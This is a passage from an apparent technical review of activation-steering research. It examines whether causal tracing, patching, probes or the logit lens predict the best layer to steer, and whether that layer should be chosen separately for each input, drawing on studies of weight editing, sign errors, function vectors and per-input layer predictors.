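Only Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared patching with another selection method by steering with both, and they ranked attention heads rather than layers. Wang and colleagues compared probes with a layer sweep, and Billa compared the logit lens with probes, fixed layers and a sweep, but neither study included patching of any kind. Bajwa and Poesio compared probe accuracy with a sweep scored by the model's verdicts, and they did not patch natural activations either.

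None of these comparisons includes causal tracing in the strict sense, with noise added to the input. Venkatesh instead used pairs of prompts with different wording, as did Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. It is therefore unknown whether causal tracing would choose better layers than d′ or the logit lens, which need far less compute.

A practitioner can also use one of the quicker methods to shortlist layers for a sweep. Testing five layers at five strengths on 50 prompts takes 1,250 runs instead of 8,000. This helps only if the shortlist contains a good layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the five layers nearest the probing peak are 23 to 27, so sweeping only those would have missed the best steering layer, 20.

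## Does the layer with the largest tracing effect steer best?

On the evidence so far, the layer with the largest tracing effect does not reliably steer best. The obvious test is to trace a behaviour at every layer, steer at every layer and compare the two effects across layers. Researchers did something close to this in 2023, but they edited the model's weights instead of steering it. Later studies steer, but most cover only a few layers or locate the behaviour by a method other than tracing.

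### An early test with weight edits

Meng and colleagues' fact-editing method, ROME, replaces one fact with another by changing the weights of a single MLP. For instance, it can make a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default because of the average tracing results. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers.

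If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knows. Many of them peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that these methods edit, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The measure of success was

rewrite score = [P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before] / [1 − P(new answer) before]

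A rewrite score of 1 means the edited model is certain of the new answer. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

They also edited the facts at nine different layers and calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores was explained by the choice of layer and by each fact's tracing effect at that layer. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

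This is partly a ceiling effect. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and the 94.7% probably mostly reflects the failure of edits at layer 28. However, Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, fine-tuning and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these variants, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, so tracing could have explained much more, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It was most informative when the edit had to restore the right answer on a prompt with a noised subject, as in tracing itself. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset and with other ways of summarising the tracing grid.

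This may seem to conflict with the success of ROME, whose default layer came from tracing. But a good average layer is compatible with a useless ranking for individual facts, as these invented numbers show:

| | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average tracing effect | **0.35** | 0.30 |
| Rewrite score, either fact | **0.99** | 0.97 |

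Layer 6 has the larger average tracing effect and is also the better layer to edit for both facts. Choosing the layer by each fact's own ranking would mean editing fact B at layer 18, which works slightly worse. The agreement between the averages could also be luck, since edits work well at nearly every layer.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where the model carries information during a run, which need not be where an edit can change the output. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers have added to the residual stream. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, though only some of them happen to.

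A steering vector might override other layers in the same way. But ROME computes a separate change for each fact, whereas a mean-difference vector is the same for every prompt and can't be adjusted for a poorly chosen layer. The choice of layer may therefore matter more for steering than for ROME.

### What a successful intervention proves

A change in behaviour after steering at the place a ranking selected can be weak evidence for the ranking, though researchers often take it as confirmation. Wang and Veitch (2025) show this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and selected the 16 heads where a probe best separated truthful from untruthful answers. They compared these with 16 random sets of 16 heads.

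With mean-difference vectors, the selected heads worked much better, and the random ones often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. But the vectors might have been far from the best ones for the random heads, so Wang and Veitch next trained an edit for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Each trained edit adds

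(a · o) W b

to the residual stream, where o is the combined output of the layer's heads and W is the matrix that writes this output into the stream. The vector b can be nonzero only for the heads in the set. It sets the direction of the change, and a · o sets its strength.

Trained edits at the selected heads made the model about as truthful as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Edits at the random heads often did as well. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 random heads, one head at a time, and five of these heads matched the unrestricted training. None of the five had high probe accuracy.

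These edits are more flexible than ordinary steering. The vector a is unrestricted, so the strength of an edit at even a single head can depend on the output of every head in the layer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a fixed vector would work at any head.

The probe and the mean-difference vector come from the same activations, which helps explain why the selected heads first looked special. Where the truthful and untruthful examples overlap heavily, the probe is inaccurate and the vector is likely to be noisy. The ranking may therefore show where taking the mean difference produces good vectors, without showing where the model represents truthfulness. That is still useful for steering with mean-difference vectors, but much less useful for steering with trained vectors.

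Wang and Veitch used probes, but the same reasoning applies to tracing. Successful steering at the top-ranked layer supports the ranking only if steering at other layers works less well.

### Do patching peaks match the best steering layers?

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the layer with the largest tracing effect to the layer that steers best, using twelve simple tasks, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, in six models. Nadaf made each steering vector by subtracting the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with correct examples, and added it at the last token. Nadaf then tried a range of layers and strengths to find the best layer for each task.

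| Model | Layers where patching worked well | Average best steering layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12–18 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24–32 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, both versions | 22–36 | 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B, both versions | 14–22 | 13.2 |

Nadaf describes this as substantial overlap and as a convergence between two independent measurements. In three of the four rows, the average best steering layer is just below the patching range. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it is more than 12 layers below.

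The two measurements may also be less independent than they seem. Nadaf patched between two steered runs, one with a vector from the matching prompt template and the other with a vector from a different template. If both vectors enter the same prompt at the same layer, the two runs are identical below that layer, so patching can't recover anything there. The patching range would then start at or above the steering layer, regardless of where the model normally performs the task.

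The results for individual tasks also weaken the link between patching and steering. With the best settings, steering reached at least 90% accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation in every model, but patching recovered at most 20%, and nothing in two of the models.

There is better evidence that causal selection can help in general. In their study of Generative Causal Mediation, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that heads ranked by patching usually steered better than heads ranked by probes. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar advantage for layers in models that generate audio. In one preference test, CAA limited to the layers identified by activation patching won 47% of comparisons, against 15% for CAA at all layers. The same limit improved a steering method that normally selects its own sites by how well they separate examples,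 but it made Concept Sliders, which works through the model's weights, considerably worse. Whether localisation helps therefore depends on the kind of intervention, which is one more reason not to apply the results on weight editing directly to steering.

### The same location in five models, with different results

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases where a model gets one sign wrong in an otherwise correct long calculation. They compared five models on determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts. For each solution, they replayed the model's own text up to the sign and examined how the model chose between plus and minus.

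They located this choice mainly with the logit lens and with direct attribution, which calculates how much each layer's output contributes to the final logits. Neither is causal tracing. The logit lens gives the lead of the written sign over the other sign at every layer, and in most cases the lead peaked in the last quarter of the model. Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted a direction that stands for "minus" at the few late layers that contributed most. The table shows how often this changed a wrongly written minus sign to a plus at the highest strength:

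| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Mistral-Small-24B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant errors with a peak in the last quarter | 72% | 80% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Minus signs flipped, determinants | 39% | 28% | 35% | 34% | 3% |
| Minus signs flipped, integration by parts | 54% | 37% | 81% | 76% | 4% |

Phi-4 had the most consistent location and was by far the hardest to steer. On integration problems not used to choose the layers, the intervention flipped 13 of 14 errors in Llama but only about 4% in Phi-4. Because the Llama sample is small, the 81% in the table, which includes the earlier cases, is probably a better estimate. A random direction of the same length flipped 1 of 923 cases.

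The measure of localisation has two weaknesses, however. A model's prediction usually becomes more definite in the later layers, so we would expect a late peak in almost any model. The logit lens also does not measure how much the output depends on a particular layer. Because the study mainly compares models rather than layers, it can't show whether the highest-ranked layer in each model was the best one to steer.

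Agarwal and colleagues also ran causal tests, which did not predict steering well either. When they removed the contributions of the five main layers together, the wrong sign's lead collapsed in Llama but hardly changed in Mistral or Phi-4. Mistral was one of the easiest models to steer, though by this test it should have been as hard as Phi-4.

They propose that layers which always push towards minus are easy to steer, while layers which strengthen whichever sign the model has already chosen are hard to steer. Their results don't fit this well. They describe Llama as a pure case of the second kind, but it was the easiest model to steer on integration by parts, while Qwen, their purest case of the first kind, was harder to steer than every model except Phi-4.

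An intervention that flips wrong signs can also flip correct ones. In Llama, the same intervention on determinants made 131 of 138 correct minus signs wrong, and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction the researchers found controls whether the model writes a minus, but does not distinguish wrong minus signs from correct ones.

### A weak trial dose as a predictor

A weak trial of an intervention might show how a model will respond, even if the location of the behaviour doesn't. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Memory Localization*, using three small models and questions from nine public datasets. For each question, they made several vectors intended to shift the model between a right and a wrong answer. They added each vector at a strength of 0.1, in both directions, and used the results to try to predict its effects at 0.25 and 0.5.

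They compared this trial with static features, which come from reading activations without steering, such as how well the vector separates the two classes of examples and how strongly activations project onto it. The static features do not include tracing effects.

The table shows each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case where the effect occurs above a random case where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The baseline uses the model's initial confidence and basic information about the question, the method and the layer.

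| Effect to predict | Model | Baseline | With static features | With trial dose as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended answer shifts | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.663 | 0.678 | 0.798 |
| | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.684 | 0.695 | 0.779 |
| | Ministral-3-3B | 0.667 | 0.687 | 0.775 |
| Related knowledge suffers | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.577 | 0.568 | 0.840 |
| | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.488 | 0.483 | 0.772 |
| | Ministral-3-3B | 0.556 | 0.564 | 0.820 |

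Static features hardly improved on the baseline, while the trial dose helped a lot, especially in predicting damage. Its benefit in predicting the intended answer depended on the type of predictor. A linear predictor reached only 0.63 to 0.70 even with the trial dose.

It isn't surprising that a small dose predicts the effect of a larger one, because both trials measure the same effect on the same test questions. The prediction is still useful, since a trial at two strengths takes far less compute than testing the full range. The study is less useful for choosing a layer, because Jing and colleagues tested only two preselected layers in each model. They also measured how the model rates given answers, and their steering did not reliably correct wrong answers when the model wrote freely. Comparing trial doses with tracing effects across all layers would be more informative for choosing a layer,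 but they did not do this.

### Patching restores one state, steering adds an average

One reason patching and steering give different results is that patching uses the right activation for each prompt, while steering adds the same vector to all of them. Let δᵢ be the difference between the clean and corrupted activation for prompt pair i, and δ̄ the average of these differences. Let wᵢ be the gradient of the output score for that pair, as in attribution patching. For small changes,

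average patching effect = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · δᵢ

average steering effect with α = 1 = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · δ̄

and so

patching effect − steering effect = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · (δᵢ − δ̄)

If the gradient is the same for every prompt, the differences from the average cancel out, and patching predicts the effect of steering exactly. The more the useful direction varies between prompts, the more the effects of patching and steering can differ.

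For example, suppose the activation has two numbers. One pair has δ = (1, 1) and w = (0.1, 0.8), and the other has δ = (1, −1) and w = (0.1, −0.8). Patching has an effect of 0.9 on both pairs. The steering vector is the average difference, (1, 0). The second numbers cancel, so steering has an effect of only 0.1 on each pair.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of about this size in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers gave the model long sequences of words produced by a random walk on a hidden map, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. The map arranged 16 words in either a grid or a ring. The researchers measured whether the model favoured the grid neighbours or the ring neighbours, using pairs of prompts that ended in the same word.

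Patching the last token's residual stream from a grid prompt into a ring prompt recovered 0.60 of the difference at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The steering vector was the average grid activation minus the average ring activation. Averaged over layers 20 to 28, it recovered 0.09 with α = 1, 0.18 with α = 2 and 0.45 with α = 5. Random vectors of the same length and vectors made from shuffled labels had almost no effect, so the steering vector contained information about the map.

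Kowalyshyn and colleagues give the same explanation for the gap. The vector captures the general difference between the grid and the ring, but the words to favour depend on the current word, and one average vector can't specify them for all 16 words. The gap might be smaller for a behaviour such as refusal, where similar opening words suit many prompts.

Patching and steering both had stronger effects at deeper layers in this study, so the tested layers with larger patching effects were broadly the better ones to steer. But last-token patching and next-word scores both favour late layers in any model, so this overlap may have little to do with the task.

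### Steering can work where patching does nothing

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found layers where the usual relationship is reversed. They used prompts with ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They corrupted these prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish word for "cat". For each model, they chose one task and one layer where steering with function vectors worked well.

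The table shows how far each intervention on the last token moved the model towards the right answer, scaled so that patching the chosen layer and all later ones has an effect of 1.

| | Qwen, past tense, layer 7 | Llama, translation, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Patching the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, shortened to the length of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
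| Steering vector, normal length | 0.544 | 0.824 |

Ranking layers by the effect of patching the last token would have put these layers near the bottom, so a practitioner using that ranking would have missed them. One probable reason is that the last token has received little information from the examples by layer 7 or 8. Restoring its activation there changes little, and later layers still draw information from the shuffled examples.

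Steering succeeded because the vectors were far larger than anything patching would insert. They were 77 times as long as the typical difference between clean and corrupted activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Patching shows how the model responds to naturally occurring activations, so it gives little indication of what a change this large will do.

With such large vectors, success may not depend on having the right direction. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one of the same length, though a random vector was much weaker. In Llama, only the intended vector worked. The natural difference between the clean and corrupted activations had almost no positive effect when Shih and colleagues enlarged it to the same length.

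In a related case from the sign-error study, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the activation just before a wrong sign with an average from correct solutions. This repaired almost no errors, even in models where subtracting the minus direction worked. Some layers push towards minus whether or not minus is right. Patching can't detect this push because it is the same in both runs, but steering can still remove it.

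Knowing where a model stores the relevant information can be enough to steer it if that information is all in one place. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to update a simple state step by step and write down each intermediate state. They then changed one part of the state inside the model, at the token where it had just been written, without changing the visible text. The edit used only 16 directions at layer 12 and was as large as the natural difference between the two states. In the two versions of the task, the model's next step followed the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. Ordinary behaviours such as sycophancy may have no single token where the relevant information can be edited.

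### What later layers do with the vector

An early steering vector often works like an instruction that later layers have to carry out. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nadaf added a vector for naming capitals at layer 4 and reached 88% accuracy with the best prompt template. The logit lens, applied to the steered activations, placed the right capital among the top ten words for at most 7.8% of prompts at any layer, so the vector evidently did not insert the answer itself. Following Billa's advice to steer where the logit lens finds the answer most often would have meant steering near the end of the model.

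Shih and colleagues tested how long such a vector has to remain in the residual stream by adding it at the usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. The effect disappeared when they subtracted the vector early, and survived only when they subtracted it late in the model. The effect therefore seems to depend on the vector being present at many layers, rather than on the first few layers converting it into a lasting representation of the task. This favours adding the vector fairly early, even at layers where the natural activation has no measurable tracing effect.

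The later layers can also counteract a vector. In Phi-4, about 15 late MLPs push towards the chosen sign, so subtracting the minus direction at a few of them leaves the others in place. The wrong sign also led by a wide margin, with a median of 17.8 logits on determinants. Replacing the outputs of the 15 main layers with averages reduced that margin by only 1.34, so the number of layers involved doesn't fully explain the resistance to steering. Self-repair by other parts of the model may account for some of the rest. Agarwal and colleagues could flip only about half of the errors, even when they adjusted the strength for each case.

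This kind of redundancy may help a practitioner who wants to produce a behaviour rather than remove one, because several layers can then be suitable places to add the vector.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the choice of layer can matter surprisingly little when the vector is trained for that layer. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one vector at a time to improve the mathematical performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Vectors at most layers improved performance, many by similar amounts.

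However, the vectors worked in different ways. In Qwen, the vector at the last layer mainly made the model begin its solution with the word "To". Adding this word to the end of the prompt produced about three quarters of the same gain. The vector one layer earlier acted mainly through the last layer's MLP and also promoted words such as "calculations". Vectors from earlier layers changed as they passed through the model, and by the time they reached a later layer, they were nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. A flat steering curve can therefore result from several mechanisms, and we would learn little about the others by tracing the one the model normally uses.

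Qwen's trained vectors also did worse at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the rescaling step at the start of layer 25. Patching might not reveal such a problem, because it restores an activation that this step normally handles, whereas adding a steering vector may produce one that it doesn't.

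## Should the layer be chosen anew for each input?

A layer sweep finds the layer where steering works best on average, but steering at that layer can still do little or backfire on some inputs. If those inputs respond better to steering at another layer, choosing the layer separately for each input may be worthwhile.

### Steerability of a single example

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how much individual examples respond to CAA. For each multiple-choice question, they steered with seven strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5, in steps of 0.5, and recorded the logit difference m(α) between the answer that matches the behaviour and the other one. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits these seven points. Because the strengths are symmetrical around zero, the formula is simple:

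steerability = Σ α·m(α) / Σ α² = Σ α·m(α) / 7

Suppose the logit differences for one question, from the lowest α to the highest, are −2.0, −1.2, −0.6, 0.1, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.9 (invented values). Multiplying each difference by its α and adding the results gives 9.05, so the steerability is about 1.29. Raising α by one then multiplies the odds of the matching answer by e^1.29, or about 3.6. A negative steerability means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

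Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer on average was so similar across datasets that they steered at layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen for every dataset. Individual examples varied much more in how they responded to steering. In several datasets, almost half of them had negative steerability, meaning that steering moved the model away from the intended behavior.

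Part of this variation depends on how the question presents the answers. On corrigibility questions, the model was easier to steer towards the matching answer when it was option B, even though that answer was A as often as B in the training questions. On many datasets, the model was also easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". These biases explain much of the variation in some datasets but leave most of it unexplained in others.

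*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering at layer 13 of the same Llama model moved about a third of examples in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 datasets. It was lower when the activation differences of the individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the steering vector separated the two groups of activations well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that a single fixed direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour. This explanation attributes the failures to the vector, but all of these examples were steered at the same layer, so some of them might have responded well at another.

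### Why two inputs can need different layers

*Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) first shows that this is possible in a tiny artificial model with four inputs. Layer 1 represents each input as two numbers, and layer 2 replaces any negative number with zero. The CAA vectors are (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

If the two numbers after layer 2 are a and b, the score for the behaviour is 2a + g(b) − 1. The function g falls from 0 to −3 as b goes from 0 to 4, stays at −3 until b = 12, then rises to 0 at b = 16 and 3 at b = 20.

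| Input at layer 1 | Score without steering | Steering at layer 1 | Steering at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −32) | 1 | **3** | 0 |
| (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | **6** |
| (0, −8) | −1 | **1** | −2 |
| (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | **4** |

For the third input, steering at layer 1 gives (1, −14), which layer 2 turns into (1, 0), for a score of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The harmful part of the vector disappears because the second number was negative anyway. Steering after layer 2 gives (1, 4), which scores 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. For the fourth input, steering at layer 1 lowers the second number from 16 to 10, where g is at its minimum, while steering at layer 2 raises it to 20.

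A layer sweep would select layer 2. Steering there raises the average score from 0 to 2 but moves two of the four inputs the wrong way. Choosing the better layer for each input would move all four the right way and raise the average to 3.5.

This example proves only that such cases can exist. It depends on an unusual score that first falls and then rises. With a score that is linear in the logits, the same layer would be best for all four inputs. Real models have many more non-linear steps after the steered layer, so the best layer may vary even without such a score.

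### Predicting the layer from the prompt

Gadgil and colleagues then measured steerability at every layer of the same two models for 13 of the behaviours from the earlier study, including corrigibility, narcissism and utilitarianism. Using each input's best layer instead of one fixed layer per behaviour increased average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen, which has 40. If the best layers were spread evenly over the model, the average distance would be 8 or 9 layers in Llama and 10 to 13 in Qwen. The best layers therefore cluster loosely around the fixed one.

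The best layer for a new prompt can't be computed directly, because computing steerability requires knowing which answer matches the behaviour. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network for each behaviour to predict the layer from an embedding of the prompt, which comes from a separate OpenAI model. They trained each network on the best layers for 400 questions, which takes seconds. The sweep that finds those layers takes 7 to 13 hours per behaviour, but choosing a fixed layer requires the same sweep.

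They tested the predictor both with CAA and with Learn to Steer, a method that computes a different vector for each input. The table shows average results on test questions, including those for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers:

| Model and method | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Inputs steered the right way, fixed layer | Inputs steered the right way, predicted layer |
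|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 1.259 | 1.502 | 75% | 85% |
| Llama-2-7B, Learn to Steer | 2.098 | 2.363 | 90% | 92% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, CAA | 1.493 | 1.675 | 83% | 85% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Learn to Steer | 1.888 | 2.071 | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B, CAA | 0.229 | 0.985 | 52% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B, Learn to Steer | 0.873 | 0.982 | 78% | 80% |

With CAA, the predictor raises steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, the two smaller models. The ideal gains are 55% and 86%, so the predictor achieves about 35% of the possible improvement in Llama and 14% in Qwen. These shares are approximate because the ideal percentages may average over behaviours differently.

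Changing the vector for each input helped more than changing the layer. At a fixed layer, replacing CAA with Learn to Steer raised steerability by 67% in Llama and 26% in Qwen. This fits Braun's view that using a single vector for every input is a large part of the problem.

The predictor also worked on prompts unlike those in its training set. Gadgil and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to have the trait or not to have it, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With CAA, the predicted layer beat the fixed one in all four conditions, by 14% to 47% in Llama and 12% to 29% in Qwen. In a few cases, such as narcissism in Qwen, average steerability was negative with the fixed layer but positive with the predicted layers.

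For open-ended text, Gadgil and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prewritten replies, one truthful or safe and the other not. With CAA, average steerability for safety rose from −0.05 to 0.86 in Llama and from 5.04 to 5.98 in Qwen. The truthfulness averages for CAA are identical in the two models, which is probably a copying error. With Learn to Steer, the predicted layer did slightly worse than the fixed one for truthfulness in Qwen, though the difference was within the margin of error. A judge model rated the steered replies as fluent and coherent as the unsteered ones, but it did not grade their truthfulness or safety.

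### Why the ideal gain is too high

The figures of 55% and 86% come from using the highest value in each input's sweep as the result for that input, so they overestimate how well a suitable layer would work for the same question in general.

Picking the layer that steers best on each prompt can overstate the benefit of choosing per input, because accidental features of the prompt, such as which answer is option A, may favour one layer over another. Repeated runs would not reveal this, since steering the same prompt twice gives almost exactly the same result. Suppose ten layers all have an average steerability of 1.0 over many wordings of a question, and each wording shifts every layer's value independently, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the ten values will then be about 1.46 on average, an apparent gain of 46% over any fixed layer. When the chosen layer is tested on a new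 wording of the same question, its average falls back to 1.0.

One can avoid this by choosing the layer on one wording and measuring steerability on another. The predictor's results also avoid it, because Gadgil and colleagues measured them on questions they had not used to choose layers. The gains of 19% and 12% are therefore real on new questions, while 55% and 86% are upper limits that a usable method might never reach.

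The distance between the best layer and the fixed one can also be misleading. Suppose a question has a steerability of 1.49 at layer 13, the fixed layer, and 1.51 at layer 17, with similar values in between. The best layer is four layers away, but steering at the fixed layer loses only about 1% of the steerability. A small change in the question's wording could move the best layer back to 13 without any practical effect.

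The predictor's errors suggest that, for many inputs, a few layers work nearly as well as the best one. On the two open-ended tasks, it found the exact best layer only 40% to 45% of the time, yet it usually improved steerability. Gadgil and colleagues also found that steering each input at its second- or third-best layer still beat the fixed layer on average. When they trained the predictor to choose whichever of a question's three best layers was most common, it improved slightly, from 1.502 to 1.538 in Llama, so learning some of the variation in the best layer evidently didn't help.

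### Ranking several layers for each prompt

*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) extends the idea to several layers. It studies six traits, such as conscientiousness and a desire to create allies, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers. Each question asks whether the model would make a certain statement, and the answer that fits the trait is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest. The paper measures how many percentage points steering adds to the probability of the fitting answer, and focuses on questions where this probability was below 99% before steering.

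Their method uses an embedding of the prompt in three steps:

1. A small network ranks all 32 layers by how much steering at each one should help.
2. A separate classifier predicts whether "Yes" or "No" fits the trait.
3. A stopping rule steers at the top layer, then the top two, and so on up to five, and measures the probability of the predicted answer each time. It stops once adding a layer no longer helps.

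The classifier doesn't reverse the steering vector. It only tells the stopping rule which answer should become more likely.

To find the upper limit, Nelwan and Wicaksono tried all 4,960 sets of three layers on every test question. Steering the top three layers from the predicted ranking reached 93% of this limit in Llama and 66% in Aya, averaged over the traits. The Aya figure is less certain because steering could noticeably improve only 8 to 32 questions per trait. With the stopping rule, the method used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. Over all questions, the increase was 8.8 percentage points, about the same as the 8.6 from always steering three layers.

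Choosing other layers could not correct the model's answer on every input. The model strongly favoured the wrong answer on 206 test inputs, and it kept that answer on 155 of them under every method tested, including the exhaustive search.

### Is it the layer or the answer?

A ranking can do well without finding anything specific to the individual prompt. If the vector favours "Yes" at some layers and "No" at others, knowing which answer fits the trait is enough to choose good layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested this by choosing just two fixed sets of three layers on the training questions, one for each answer. For each test question, the classifier predicted the fitting answer and thereby selected the set. The table shows the average increase over all six traits and two ways of setting the strength:

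| How to choose three layers | Llama-3-8B | Aya-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set for all inputs | 22.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Two fixed sets, one per predicted answer | 25.9 | 17.5 |
| Predicted ranking for each input | 26.3 | 13.8 |
| Best set for each input, found by trying all of them | 28.1 | 18.4 |

Using two fixed sets instead of one closed 61% of the gap to the maximum in Llama and 83% in Aya. The individual ranking closed 67% of the gap in Llama and 7% in Aya. It beat the two fixed sets in only 4 of 12 comparisons in Llama and in none of the 12 in Aya.

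Finding those two sets took 155 times as many steered runs as training the ranking. When both methods used the same number of runs, the ranking won 8 of the 12 comparisons in Llama but still none in Aya. Someone with limited compute might therefore prefer the ranking for Llama.

Nelwan and Wicaksono also tried to rule out selection bias from taking the maximum. They steered each input with the best layers of a different input that had the same fitting answer, and found that an input's own layers did better for every trait in both models. They conclude that the differences between inputs are real. However, the exhaustive search had already found the set of layers that works best on each input, so another input's set could not have done better.

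The size of the loss is more informative. On average, borrowed layers kept about 89% of the increase in Llama and 68% in Aya. Layers borrowed from an input with the opposite answer can keep much less. For the trait of wanting to maximise one's impact on the world, the increase in Llama was 33.0 points with an input's own layers, 30.0 with layers borrowed from an input with the same answer and 13.0 with layers from one with the opposite answer.

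The predictor in *Where to Steer* may also have gained some of its advantage by recognising the answer. Eight of the paper's 13 behaviours use only "Yes" and "No" as answers, and Tan and colleagues had already found that steering favours some answers over others. The results for Qwen3-32B would fit this explanation. At the fixed layer, CAA steered only 52% of inputs the right way, as we would expect if the vector mostly pushed towards the same answer whatever the question. Predicting the layer helped CAA far more than it helped Learn to Steer, which already adapts the vector to the input and improved by only 12%.

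This remains a guess because Gadgil and colleagues did not test one fixed layer per answer, and Nelwan and Wicaksono did not rerun the original predictor. Such a test would be easy to add, since the sweep already contains the necessary measurements.

It is also unclear how this approach transfers to ordinary use. The classifier picked the wrong answer in only 3.4% of test cases, and someone who can predict the desired answer that reliably could give that answer directly instead of steering the model. An open-ended request has no "Yes" or "No" to predict, so a method that relies on this classifier can't choose layers for it.

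### Does the mediating layer vary too?

Even if the best steering layer does vary between inputs, the layer that mediates the behaviour may not. CAA's vector at each layer is an average over many prompts, so the layer where it best matches the useful direction can differ between questions. Suppose two questions both depend on information that reaches the last token at layer 14, but the vector matches best at layer 12 for one and layer 17 for the other. The best steering layer then differs between the questions, although the mediating layer is the same. The mediating layer can also vary without changing which layers are good for steering, if steering works equally well across a broad band.

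None of these studies measured tracing effects, so they can't settle whether the mediating layer varies. Earlier evidence that causal effects peak at different layers for different prompts doesn't settle it either, because it comes from other prompts and tasks. To find out, a researcher would have to trace and steer the same inputs. The instructions that Tan and colleagues added to their prompts would provide suitable pairs, for example one prompt that tells the model it subscribes to deontology and another that tells it that it does not. The experiment could run as follows:

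1. Write two versions of each question, with different wording and the answer options in the opposite order.
2. At each layer, patch the last token's residual stream from the run with the positive instruction into the run with the negative one. Note the first layer where the tracing effect exceeds 0.5.
3. Steer the same token of the negative prompt at each layer, and note where steerability is highest.
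4. Correlate the two layers across questions about one behaviour, taking the tracing result from one version and the steering result from the other.

Using different versions in step 4 prevents accidental features of a single prompt from creating agreement. The researcher should also compare each measurement between the two versions. If the best steering layer changes whenever the wording does, it can't correlate strongly with anything, so a weak correlation would be little evidence about mediation. It would also help to analyse questions whose fitting answer is "Yes" separately from those whose fitting answer is "No", so that a difference between the two groups isn't mistaken for a difference between individual inputs.

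For 200 questions and a 32-layer model, this takes 12,800 patched runs and 77,200 steered ones, each predicting a single token. The same data would show whether tracing helps choose a layer for each input. The researcher would choose a layer from the tracing curve for one version of a question, steer the other version at that layer, and compare the result with steering at a fixed layer and at the layer indicated by another question's curve. If the question's own curve beats only the fixed layer, the advantage could come from information shared by all questions with the same answer. If it also beats the curves of other questions with the same answer, the curve contains information specific to that input.

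Hase and colleagues made a similar comparison for weight edits and found that each fact's own tracing effect barely predicted where an edit would work.

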